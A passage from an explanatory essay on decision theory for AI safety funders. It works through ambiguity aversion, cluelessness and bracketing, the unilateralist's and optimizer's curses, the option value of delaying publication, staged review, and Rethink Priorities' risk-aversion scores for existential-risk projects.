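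One drawback is that the ranking of two projects can depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose a new proposal would lower the risk by 1.5 points if the 35% estimate were right but raise it by 3 points if the 5% estimate were right. Its worst regret is 4.05 points, so the rule rejects it. But adding it to the options raises the research project's worst regret to 1.35 points and the alternative's to 1.1, so the funder switches to the alternative.

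### Why ambiguity matters even if only the world counts

With only two possible futures, outcome risk aversion gave no reason to choose the alternative project, because the research project offered the higher overall chance of survival. That argument no longer works, because the funder cannot calculate a single overall chance of survival for the research project. If the probability of backfire is between 5% and 35%, the research project leaves the risk of catastrophe between 8.95% and 9.85%, compared with 9.6% for the alternative.

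A funder who thought all the estimates in the range equally likely could average them, get 20%, and conclude that the research project leaves a risk of 9.4%. An ambiguity-averse funder would not average them. They may care only about whether humanity survives and still prefer a known 9.6% risk to one that could be 9.85%. Ambiguity aversion can therefore count against a possible backfire even if the funder gives no special importance to their own part in it. To combine ambiguity aversion with risk aversion, Buchak suggests calculating the REU on each estimate and then applying α-maximin. This changes little here, since with squared probabilities the value of α at which the funder abandons the research project is still about 0.72.

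However, the funder must decide whether to focus on ambiguity about the project's effect or about the total risk. In the running example, the initial risk is exactly 10%, so the choice makes no difference. Suppose instead that experts put the initial risk at either 5% or 20%, and that a project would raise the risk to 7% in the first case and lower it to 16% in the second. If we apply maximin to the project's effect, the worst case is an increase of 2 percentage points, and the funder rejects the project. If we apply maximin to the total risk, the worst case is 20% without the project and 16% with it, so the funder supports it. Under α-maximin, a funder who looks at the total risk supports the project whenever α is above 1/3, as it is for every ambiguity-averse funder.

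Greaves and colleagues make the same distinction. They say the level of extinction risk is already extremely ambiguous, and they see no particular reason to think that projects to reduce it add to that ambiguity. Aversion to ambiguity in one's own effect is also less closely tied to what is good for the world. It doesn't have to lead to dominated choices, as aversion to risk in one's own effect can, but the combined choices of several people with this attitude can still produce a worse result.

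In their example, two people each bet on one of the urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. One person wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, each person prefers the known urn when α is above 0.62. But if both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so together they are certain to save the equivalent of 10.5 lives, compared with 10 if both choose the known urn.

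A single funder can use the same kind of hedge. Buchak describes two charities that each produce either 1 or 2 units of good per $100. The chance of the better result could be 25% or 75% for either charity, but the two chances always add to 100%, perhaps because the charities rely on opposing theories. Giving $200 to one charity has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units, while splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3, so an ambiguity-averse donor splits it. Funding two safety projects that depend on rival theories could remove ambiguity in the same way, but funding two whose chances are unrelated would not. If other donors already support one of the theories heavily, the best hedge may be to put all the money into the other.

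### Which estimates count, and what happens when we learn more?

The most obvious objection to these rules is that they depend on which estimates the funder admits. Under maximin, the research project beats the alternative if the highest admissible chance of backfire is below about 27%, and loses otherwise. One critic with a higher estimate can therefore decide the result, even if everyone else expects the project to be safe.

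A defender of maximin can reply that the set should include only estimates that fit the evidence. This excludes wild guesses, but reasonable people may disagree about what fits. A risk-neutral funder faces a similar problem, since they must pick one probability of backfire and their choice also changes at 27%. However, an error in that single estimate changes the choice only if it moves the estimate across 27%. Under maximin, adding one extreme estimate can change the choice even if all the others stay the same. Giving more weight to the favourable estimate reduces this problem, but estimates between the extremes still have no effect.

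Ambiguity-averse choosers can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a funder knows that a project has an even chance of lowering the risk by 3 points or raising it by 1. The expected reduction is 1 point, so a funder who follows maximin supports it. Somebody then offers a free evaluation that will predict whether the project will work. Its accuracy is unknown, and the chance of a correct prediction could be anything from 10% to 90%, whether the project works or not.

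If the evaluation is favourable, the chance that the project will work equals the evaluation's accuracy, which may be only 10%. If it is unfavourable, the chance equals one minus the accuracy, which may also be only 10%. Either way, the lowest expected reduction is

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 points,

and the funder rejects the project. The funder can foresee this, so by their own present standards they should refuse to read the evaluation, or even pay to avoid it. A risk-neutral chooser with a single probability for everything would never do so, because they could always ignore information that didn't help.

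The funder could avoid the problem by deciding in advance to support the project whatever the evaluation predicts. That plan has an expected reduction of 1 point however accurate the evaluation is. But once they have read the prediction, keeping to the plan means breaking the rule they claim to follow. The funder could also add estimates to the original set until the earlier and later judgments agree. They would then be consistent, but they would reject the project from the start, even though they know its chance of success is one half. Defenders of ambiguity aversion may prefer to accept the inconsistency, since the usual alternative is to invent a figure for the evaluation's accuracy. The inconsistency is still a serious problem for a funder in a new field, where untested evaluations are often the only ones available.

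### When even the sign is unknown

Maximin, α-maximin and minimax regret always rank one option above another unless they tie. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding standard, under which one option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high on every estimate and higher on at least one. With a backfire probability between 5% and 35%, the research project is better than doing nothing, but neither better nor worse than the alternative. If the estimates also included a 30% chance of success with a 30% chance of backfire, the project could increase expected risk by 0.3 points. We then couldn't say whether it was better than doing nothing, and both choices would be permissible. Philosophers call this *cluelessness*.

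Kollin and colleagues take their main example from Andreas Mogensen. A donor can pay for bed nets that protect children from malaria, or grant wishes to critically ill children. The nets do 10 units of good for one child, and the wish does 1 unit for another. But saving lives may also affect population growth, and so change the resources left for later generations. In their invented figures, the future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, and between 30% and 80% if the donor buys the nets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. Because nobody can estimate the long-run effects more precisely, the nets' small, clear advantage in direct good is not enough to show which option has the higher expected value.

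Anthony DiGiovanni, who is also one of Kollin's co-authors, has developed a more general argument from *unawareness*. We are often unsure how likely a known outcome is. DiGiovanni adds that many possible consequences have never occurred to us, and that we can describe others only vaguely. "AI systems take over", for example, covers many futures of very different value. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives the argument three premises:

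- to prefer an action because of its total consequences for everyone, we need grounds to expect that we would give it the higher expected value if we could add up all those consequences;
- if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds;
- our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces ordinary expected value with a version that accounts for unawareness. This gives a range of values, one for each plausible way of filling in the details we lack. When he models an AI safety project, the result is positive under some reasonable assumptions and negative under others, and he finds any way of weighing the assumptions against each other arbitrary. He concludes that considering all consequences impartially cannot justify preferring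 any action to any other.

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that both directions are equally likely, so we can't assume that unknown benefits and harms cancel out just because we don't know which are larger. Each discovery should also change our view of what remains undiscovered. For example, a funder who had worried only about capability externalities and then learned about risk compensation would have a new reason to suspect that other, unnoticed effects are also harmful. DiGiovanni thinks that people trying to improve the long-term future have found considerations that reverse their conclusions too often to trust their current ones.

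Some critics argue that if our judgments are even slightly better than chance, we should follow them. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that our judgments about an action's total consequences are better than chance. Forecasters have a good record on near-term events, but nobody has a record of predicting what civilisation will be like after it develops superintelligent AI. Unnoticed biases could also affect which possibilities occur to us.

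Another objection is that we make reasonable choices in ordinary life despite being unaware of many things. For DiGiovanni, the difference is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a 2026 online essay, doubts that there is a clear line between understanding a problem well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too poorly. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that the argument turns a difficult question into one that nobody could answer reasonably, however carefully they investigated. On this view, we should investigate further before concluding that no judgment is possible.

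The critics have the better case on narrow questions. It is hard to predict whether a new training method will help engineers build more capable systems within two years, but people can study similar methods and test their predictions. DiGiovanni has the better case on total consequences across the whole future, because nobody can check a forecast of them. The risk of an AI catastrophe this century lies between the two. If we knew that extinction would be bad, we wouldn't need to predict the rest of the future, but we would still need to know whether the project made extinction less likely. Kollin and colleagues argue that this is too complicated for us to judge with confidence.

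Cluelessness might also lead to bad sequences of choices, though this is disputed. A funder who can't rank the research project against the alternative might swap the project for the alternative, then swap the alternative for a slightly worse version of the project. Each swap seems permissible, but together they waste money. Kollin and colleagues reply that the funder should consider whole plans and reject any plan whose outcome is clearly worse than that of another available plan.

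In DiGiovanni's view, a person can still follow other values, such as honesty or compassion, when total consequences give no guidance. A funder who accepts his argument could support safety research out of duty to the people it might protect, but couldn't claim to know that this would make the world better.

### Can we set aside the effects we cannot assess?

Kollin and colleagues propose to recover some guidance by *bracketing*, which means leaving out the people for whom we can't tell which option is better. In the donation example, we can't tell which gift is better for later generations, so we leave those generations out. The nets are then better, by 10 units to 1.

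They describe two versions. *Bottom-up bracketing* considers each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom the comparison between the options is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. *Top-down bracketing* finds the largest groups for which the comparison is clear when we add up their members' welfare, and prefers an option if it is better for all of those groups. The next example, adapted from theirs, shows why the difference matters. Exactly one of two theories is right, and we have no idea which.

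| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if theory 1 is right | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, if theory 2 is right | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if theory 1 is right | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, if theory 2 is right | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option B produces more good whichever theory is right. But we can't tell which option is better for the second person or for the third, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both of them and chooses A, which gives the first person one more unit. Top-down bracketing considers all three people together and chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason, but *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version as a response centred on individual people.

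The result can also depend on what we count as a beneficiary. If the second and third people lived in the same town and we treated the town as one beneficiary, even bottom-up bracketing would choose B, because the town gets 20 units from B and 10 from A. This is a practical problem because our choices affect who will be born, so we often can't identify the same future person under both options. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the world into regions of space and time instead, but a different division could give a different answer.

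Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose the first person gets 2 units from option A, 1 from B and 0 from C. Depending on which theory is right, the second person gets 2 or 10 from A, 20 or 2 from B, and 10 or 20 from C. We can't compare A with B or B with C for the second person, so the first person's units settle both comparisons: A beats B, and B beats C. But C is better than A for the second person on either theory, by more than the first person loses, so C beats A. Someone who followed these rankings one step at a time could pay to exchange options and end up worse off. Kollin and colleagues again recommend judging whole plans, but they concede that following their method may not always lead someone to gather information when they should.

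Bracketing would probably count against the research project if we couldn't tell whether it raised or lowered the risk. Suppose the alternative is bed nets that would save one child and have no effect on AI. The child has about a 90% chance of surviving both malaria and AI with the nets, and no chance without them. For everybody else, we can't say whether the research project would be slightly better or slightly worse than the nets. Both versions of bracketing favor the nets. Some people will find this reassuring, because the donor does something that clearly helps. Others will object that the effect on one child has decided a choice that could affect billions of lives, only because we know more about the child.

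### Is safety research more exposed than its alternatives?

The direct effects of safety research are harder to estimate than those of many other projects. A health charity can compare death rates in places with and without its bed nets, but no researcher can observe how many AI catastrophes would happen with and without a particular paper. Aversion to ambiguity about direct effects therefore tends to favour charities with well-measured results.

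The contrast is weaker if we include indirect effects. Greaves and colleagues point out that projects with near-term aims also have extremely ambiguous effects on the further future, perhaps even more ambiguous than those of work on extinction risk. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to every pair of actions, so a funder who uses it to reject safety research can't claim that malaria nets, government regulation or doing nothing has better total consequences. Other work to prevent catastrophes has similar problems. Kollin and colleagues note that reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and that research to prevent pandemics might help someone make a biological weapon. Even warning the public about a danger might give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

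In the running example, we assumed that the alternative project is safe. Suppose instead that each project could also have unforeseen effects that raise or lower the risk by up to 1 point. With a backfire probability between 5% and 35%, the research project's expected effect would range from a reduction of 2.05 points to an increase of 0.85, and the alternative's from a reduction of 1.4 points to an increase of 0.6. Maximin would still favour the alternative, but only because its worst estimate is 0.25 points better, and we could no longer say that either project is better than doing nothing.

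Some supporters of work on AI risk think the uncertainty is much smaller than this. According to Kollin and colleagues, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of estimates includes one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because many of the ways the work could do harm may be unknown. The disagreement is partly about individual projects. A funder can rule out some of the highest estimates of the chance of backfire by testing whether a particular method makes models more capable and asking how a developer would use it. The funder has fewer ways to narrow the range of estimates for work whose influence depends mainly on distant political and economic changes, whether or not the grant pays for technical research.

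## Can caution be justified without risk aversion?

A funder who thinks an estimate is probably too favourable can also be cautious without giving harm extra weight. For example, they might raise the research project's chance of backfire from 20% to 30%. This revises a factual estimate, unlike multiplying the project's possible harm by 1.5, which is a value judgement. At 30%, even a risk-neutral funder would choose the alternative project.

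Estimates can be too favourable because the most optimistic person often makes the decision, or because researchers want to believe their work helps. Even when an estimate is accurate, a risk-neutral funder may have reason to wait, because nobody can withdraw a method after publishing it.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. In one invented example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Everyone means well, but some overestimate the value of publishing and others underestimate it, and the person with the highest estimate acts.

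If the step is harmful and each of N people has an independent chance p of mistakenly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that publishing a new method would raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that several research groups could publish it. Each group estimates the effect with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and publishes if it concludes that publication would lower the risk. A single group has about a 16% chance of reaching that conclusion. The chance that at least one group publishes is 29% with two groups, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Although adding groups makes the average estimate more accurate, it also makes the most optimistic estimate more extreme.

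Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less likely to act alone, and suggest several ways to do this. People can share their evidence before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, and act only if their own estimate exceeds a higher threshold. In a version of the model where true effects average zero and vary as much as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 points for two groups and 1 point for four. People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a vote, an existing institution or even the tallest member of the group. The next table applies these remedies to five groups.

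| Rule for publishing | Chance of publishing a method that raises the risk by 1 point | Chance of publishing a method that lowers it by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Any group that expects a benefit publishes | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any group that expects a benefit above 1 point publishes | 11% | 97% |
| One group, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The groups take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The groups average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

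Sharing evidence works best here, but sometimes the evidence is itself the dangerous information. Voting requires deciding who should vote. If only groups that could publish the method have a vote, the result may be biased, because some researchers will have left the field after deciding it was dangerous.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, points out that the problem depends on people acting on their first impressions. Suppose a method is equally likely to help or harm, and each of five groups has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. A group with a favourable impression can affect the outcome only if the other four stay silent. If they are silent because they judged the method harmful, the chance that it is helpful is only 1 in 28, so the group should stay silent too. But if every group reasons this way, the others' silence is no evidence of what they think, and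 the group should go back to trusting its own impression.

The solution is for a group with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, about 15% if there are 15 groups. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful method is then 43%, compared with 99% if every group follows its first impression, but there is an 18% chance that nobody publishes a helpful one. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. The reasoning assumes that the other groups have the same result and have considered publishing it. If they haven't discovered the method, their silence is no evidence that it is dangerous.

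### Does this problem arise in practice?

One actor has sometimes released something that others had held back. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of the American magazine the *Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would. It is still hard to say whether they were wrong.

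Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that institutions often contain the problem. A scientist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing despite a warning of side effects, because later trials are designed to find them. In Armstrong's view, the problem is most serious for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and future AI belongs to all three. A safety researcher who publishes a method can't rely on later testing to stop others from misusing it.

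History also gives some reason to value people who act alone. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against leaking them, but many people now think Daniel Ellsberg was right to do so. *The Unilateralist's Curse is mostly good* defends unilateral action more generally. One example from the discussion of that essay is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to dissent. Fields that reward originality, such as modern science, may have less need to encourage people to act alone.

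The same error can stop good projects. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an online explainer, gives the example of a fund that requires all ten of its managers to agree. If a grant would lower the risk by 1 point and the managers' errors are the same size as the research groups', all ten will approve it only 18% of the time. The ARM Fund avoids this by averaging its managers' scores, but a rejected applicant can still try other funders until one is optimistic enough to approve the grant.

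### Choosing the project with the highest estimate

A single funder faces a related problem when comparing many proposals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if none of the individual estimates is biased. In one of their examples, which *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

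Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the chooser would have expected before seeing it. In the simplest case,

corrected value = k × estimate + (1 − k) × prior expectation,

k = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

Suppose the funder in the running example knows that the true effects of both kinds of project average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The typical error of the estimate is 0.5 points for the research project and 0.25 for the alternative. The research project's k is then 0.5, so its expected reduction falls from 0.6 points to 0.30. The alternative's k is 0.8, so its expected reduction falls from 0.4 points to 0.32. A risk-neutral funder would now narrowly prefer the alternative.

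This correction reduces uncertain estimates more than reliable ones, so it can resemble ambiguity aversion, but it doesn't always favour the safer project. If the true effects of research projects varied by 1 point instead of 0.5, the research project's corrected value would be 0.48 points and it would stay ahead. The correction can turn a positive estimate negative only if projects of that kind do harm on average. For AI safety, both the average and the spread are guesses, because nobody has measured the true effects of past projects.

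### Why might it pay to wait?

Economists distinguish prevention, which reduces a known risk, from precaution, which Courbage and colleagues define as reducing potential harm while information is limited but may improve. If a decision is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even for a risk-neutral chooser, because better information may arrive.

Courbage and colleagues give a two-period example that we can apply to a safety method. Publishing the method now brings a benefit of 1 in the first year. After that, it will turn out to be worth either +3 or −3, with equal probability. If the researchers wait a year, they lose the first benefit but learn which value is correct, and they publish only if it is +3.

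Publish now: 1 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.

Wait: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better still, because it keeps open the option of not publishing. This *option value* exists only because publication is irreversible. If the researchers could withdraw the method after a year without any loss, publishing now would be worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

Small changes to the example make waiting the costlier choice:

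- The method is urgent. If it brings a benefit of more than 1.5 in the first year, the researchers should publish now.
- The information is poor. If a test predicts the method's later value, it must be right more than five times in six to justify the delay.
- Somebody else may publish. If another team has more than a one-in-three chance of publishing the same method at the end of the year, the researchers gain too little control over its later effects to make up for the lost benefit.
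- The information comes only from use. If people learn about a method's dangers by trying it, waiting teaches them nothing. A limited trial may be better than either waiting or full publication.

What is delayed also matters. Researchers can postpone publishing a method while they continue to study it, but if a funder postpones the research itself, nobody learns from it in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers when to insert a fixed period of safety research into AI development. Postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger models make it more productive and early findings would have become less useful by the time those models exist. Even if both conditions hold, the delay leaves people less protected in the earlier stages, and the research period may be more dangerous if models are stronger when it comes.

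Even in theory, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution. The results are less clear when today's choice affects the size of the later danger, as with pollution. Courbage and colleagues report that Alistair and David Ulph found cases in which the prospect of better information about climate change justified higher emissions today. In a similar model, the exact shape of people's utility function determines whether they should pollute less while they wait for information. The precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration could support publishing as well as waiting. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental harm, and a safety project is, by analogy, such a measure.

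A gradual approach is often better than either extreme. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to slow its adoption.

### Are researchers too optimistic or too afraid?

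Researchers who assess their own projects have careers, funding and years of work at stake. Armstrong cites research that altered flu viruses, which could have escaped from a laboratory or helped someone make a weapon. When critics challenged the work, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Armstrong thinks it is natural for scientists to defend their field, but sees no reason to expect reviews designed for ordinary research to work well for rare disasters.

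Some people in AI safety believe that the bias is mostly the other way, toward too much caution. They argue that researchers fear making the risk worse more than they value reducing it (loss aversion), and feel responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to do (status quo bias). Fear may also lead researchers to take a vague story about harm more seriously than an equally vague story about benefit. On this view, fear of speeding up AI has done damage by keeping safety-minded people out of leading AI companies, which carry on without them, and by leading researchers to hide results that would have helped their colleagues.

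Others reply that this is no reason to ignore acceleration. Some projects speed up AI slightly and bring a large safety benefit, while others speed it up a lot for a small benefit, and researchers can tell them apart only by examining each case. A reluctance to do harm may also come from a moral rule, like a doctor's, rather than an error of judgement. Withholding an idea may do little harm if other people will soon discover it anyway, since safety researchers can then discuss it openly. But publishing it early would also do less harm in that case.

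Neither side has shown which bias is larger. A motive for error doesn't establish how big the error is, and the same researcher may be too hopeful about their own project and too fearful about everyone else's. A funder can at least apply the same standard to claims of benefit and claims of harm. If "this paper may persuade companies to take safety seriously" counts as a benefit, "this paper may help engineers to build a stronger model" should count as a harm when the evidence is equally good. The funder could also ask researchers to record predictions about how others will use a method, and check them a few years later.

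### How can review change the probabilities?

Biased or uncertain estimates are a reason to investigate before publishing. A good review makes a backfire less likely, while a risk-averse rule only changes how a funder weighs one.

Suppose that a private test catches 75% of the results that would backfire in the running example, but also stops 10% of the helpful ones, and that a result does nothing if the researchers withhold it. The research project's chance of success falls from 60% to 54%, and its chance of backfire falls from 20% to 5%. Its expected reduction rises from 0.6 points to

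0.54 × 2 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.93 points.

With these figures, and ignoring its cost, a review is worthwhile if it catches harmful results at more than twice the rate at which it stops helpful ones. A review also makes the project more acceptable to someone who especially dislikes doing harm. With the test, a funder could give harm up to about 4.5 times its usual weight and still choose the research project, compared with 4/3 without it.

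Researchers can also work in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can run a limited pilot, learn how well the technology suits it, and abandon the project if the results are poor. The paper cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that such a plan is a real option only if the possible loss is limited and the company can make a meaningful choice later. A safety team likewise gains little from a staged test if its employer has already decided to use the method.

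Scientists have used several forms of review and delay. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on those papers. These rules had no legal force, but they made it harder for one optimistic author or editor to decide alone.

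The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has long kept some of its ideas secret. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Some other safety researchers considered this too cautious. The institute moved its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024, which left less technical research for the rule to cover. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February and ending with the full one in November. This gave people time to look for misuse, although OpenAI couldn't take back a version it had already released.

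Researchers can choose an option between secrecy and full publication, such as describing a finding without releasing the code, or sharing it only with people who need it for safety work. These options may suit disputed cases such as interpretability research. But every restriction slows other safety researchers, who can't use or correct results they haven't seen. Reviewers need enough independence to disagree with the authors, and each additional reviewer could leak the result.

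### Counting the same harm twice

A funder who corrects an estimate and then applies a risk-averse rule may count the same harm twice. Suppose a funder thinks researchers have underestimated the chance that their project will backfire, and raises it from 20% to 25%, leaving the chance of success at 60%. The expected reduction falls to 0.45 points, still above the alternative's 0.4. A cruder way to allow for the researchers' optimism is to leave the chance of backfire at 20% and multiply the harm by 1.25, which also gives 0.45 points. But if the funder does both, the expected reduction falls to about 0.26 points and the alternative looks better, even though either adjustment alone would have been enough to allow for the optimism.

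A funder can reasonably both raise the researchers' estimate of the chance of backfire and give extra weight to harm, if the reasons are separate. They may believe that the true chance is 25% and also think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. To check, they can imagine learning for certain that the chance was 25%. If they would still multiply the harm, they do give it extra weight. Otherwise, the multiplier was only correcting for the researchers' optimism a second time.

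The remedies for the unilateralist's curse can overlap in the same way. If five groups vote on whether to publish a method that would lower the risk by 1 point, and each votes yes whenever it expects a benefit, they will approve the method 97% of the time. If each group also demands an expected benefit above 1 point, as it might if it were deciding alone, they will approve it only half the time.

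## How does safety research compare with the alternatives?

A funder who worries that safety research may backfire can support something else, but most of the alternatives, including safer kinds of research, regulation and slower development, could also raise the risk. Health charities are more predictable but do little about AI, and doing nothing leaves the whole risk in place. Splitting the money among several projects can help some cautious funders, though it helps less than it seems to if the projects could fail for the same reason.

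### What did the Rethink Priorities study find?

Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities is the most complete comparison of charitable projects under different kinds of risk aversion. It includes two generic projects against existential risk, one "risky" and one "conservative". The risky project is less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm, but it achieves more on average. Duffy considers two versions of each project, one whose effects last 100 to 1,000 years and one whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

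The next table shows scores for the longer-lasting versions, campaigns to free hens from cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The rule in the last column counts changes in risk rather than catastrophes averted or caused, and gives extra weight to the less favourable estimates.

| Project | Expected value | REU | REU, more ambiguity-averse | Difference-making REU | Weighted linear utility | Change in risk, more ambiguity-averse |
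|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are orders of magnitude. A score of 3 means $1,000 buys at least 1,000 units of value, and a score of −3 means it does at least 1,000 units of harm. The units differ from rule to rule, so it is best to compare scores within a column.

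The risky project ranks first under expected value and under REU without ambiguity aversion, but it is worse than doing nothing under every other rule in the table. The conservative project remains valuable to an ambiguity-averse funder because it lowers the risk even on the less favourable estimates. Its score is negative only under the two rules that give more weight to catastrophes caused than to catastrophes averted.

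Duffy revised the report in November 2023 and published scores with decimals. The risky project's expected-value score was 5.0 and the conservative project's was 4.6, so they differ by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the factor of ten between the whole-number scores. Most of the other scores changed little, but the conservative project's score under weighted linear utility fell from −2 to −3.8.

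Even mild difference-making risk aversion is enough to reject these projects. Suppose you must choose between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. According to the Rethink Priorities study, a person who insists on at least 3% and applies REU to the difference they make should reject all the existential-risk projects the study considers. A 3% threshold corresponds to a k of about 1.31 in the risk function r(P) = Pᵏ. In the running example, a k of 1.13 was enough to rank the research project below doing nothing.

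Risk aversion also affects choices between health projects. Duffy considers a campaign for road safety laws, such as helmet laws, with about a 24% chance of success. Its expected value is roughly the same as the Against Malaria Foundation's, but low to moderate difference-making risk aversion cuts its relative value by at least half.

### How far can we trust the scores?

Neither existential-risk project is specifically AI safety research, and many of the inputs are guesses or personal judgements. The study counts only direct effects, assumes that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, and doesn't consider how a donor might combine several projects. In a later discussion of the Rethink Priorities models, Duffy explained that she had used her own intuition and a Twitter poll to decide which levels of risk aversion were reasonable. The study is therefore better evidence of how each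 rule treats a certain pattern of probabilities than of what any actual grant would achieve.

Rethink Priorities' software tool has settings for AI projects. Its placeholder figures for a very large project on AI misalignment include a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 30% chance that it is harmful. The Rethink Priorities team has warned users to take all such defaults lightly. The team also agreed with a reader who found it odd that the large AI project was more likely to fail than a small one.

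In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations between health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The model evaluates existing charitable funds, including one for AI safety, under eight attitudes to risk, ranging from risk neutrality to giving significant extra weight to harm. It also allows for projects that backfire. But the AI fund supports several kinds of work, so its results don't show how technical research compares with the rest.

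### What if the alternative project can also backfire?

So far, the alternative project in the running example could never do harm. Suppose instead that it still has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by half a point, but now has a 10% chance of no effect and a 10% chance of raising the risk by 1 point. Its expected reduction falls from 0.4 points to

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 points.

It now has a 0.4% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of causing one. With squared probabilities, its difference-making REU is

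−1 + 0.999² + 0.004² = −0.00198.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Expected reduction | Difference-making REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 9.4% | 0.6 points | −0.0118 |
| Alternative project | 9.7% | 0.3 points | −0.0020 |
| Doing nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The difference-making rule now ranks doing nothing first, although doing nothing leaves the highest chance of catastrophe. It ranks all three options in reverse order of their effect on survival. The alternative is four times as likely to avert a catastrophe as to cause one, but squaring the 0.4% chance of success shrinks it to almost nothing.

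The result depends on whether the funder applies the rule to catastrophes or to changes in risk. If they apply it to changes in risk, the alternative's possible differences are −1, 0 and +0.5 points, and its REU is −1 + 0.81 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.13 points. It then beats doing nothing, while the research project's REU is still −0.36 points. Duffy's conservative project similarly has a positive score when the rule is applied to changes in risk and a negative one when it is applied to catastrophes.

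The best choice also depends on how averse the funder is to causing harm. If the funder multiplies harm by m, the research project is best when m is below 1.6, the alternative is best between 1.6 and 4, and doing nothing is best above 4. A funder who gives harm twice the weight of an equal benefit should therefore fund the alternative rather than do nothing.

### Is research with fewer capability gains safer?

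The smallest change a cautious funder can make is to support safety research that is unlikely to make AI systems more capable, such as work on anomaly detection or on removing dangerous knowledge. This should reduce the most direct way the funding could backfire. But developers could still respond to a safer system by taking more risk, or mistake a partial fix for a complete one. A method that makes models more obedient could also help someone misuse them, even if it doesn't make them more capable in general.

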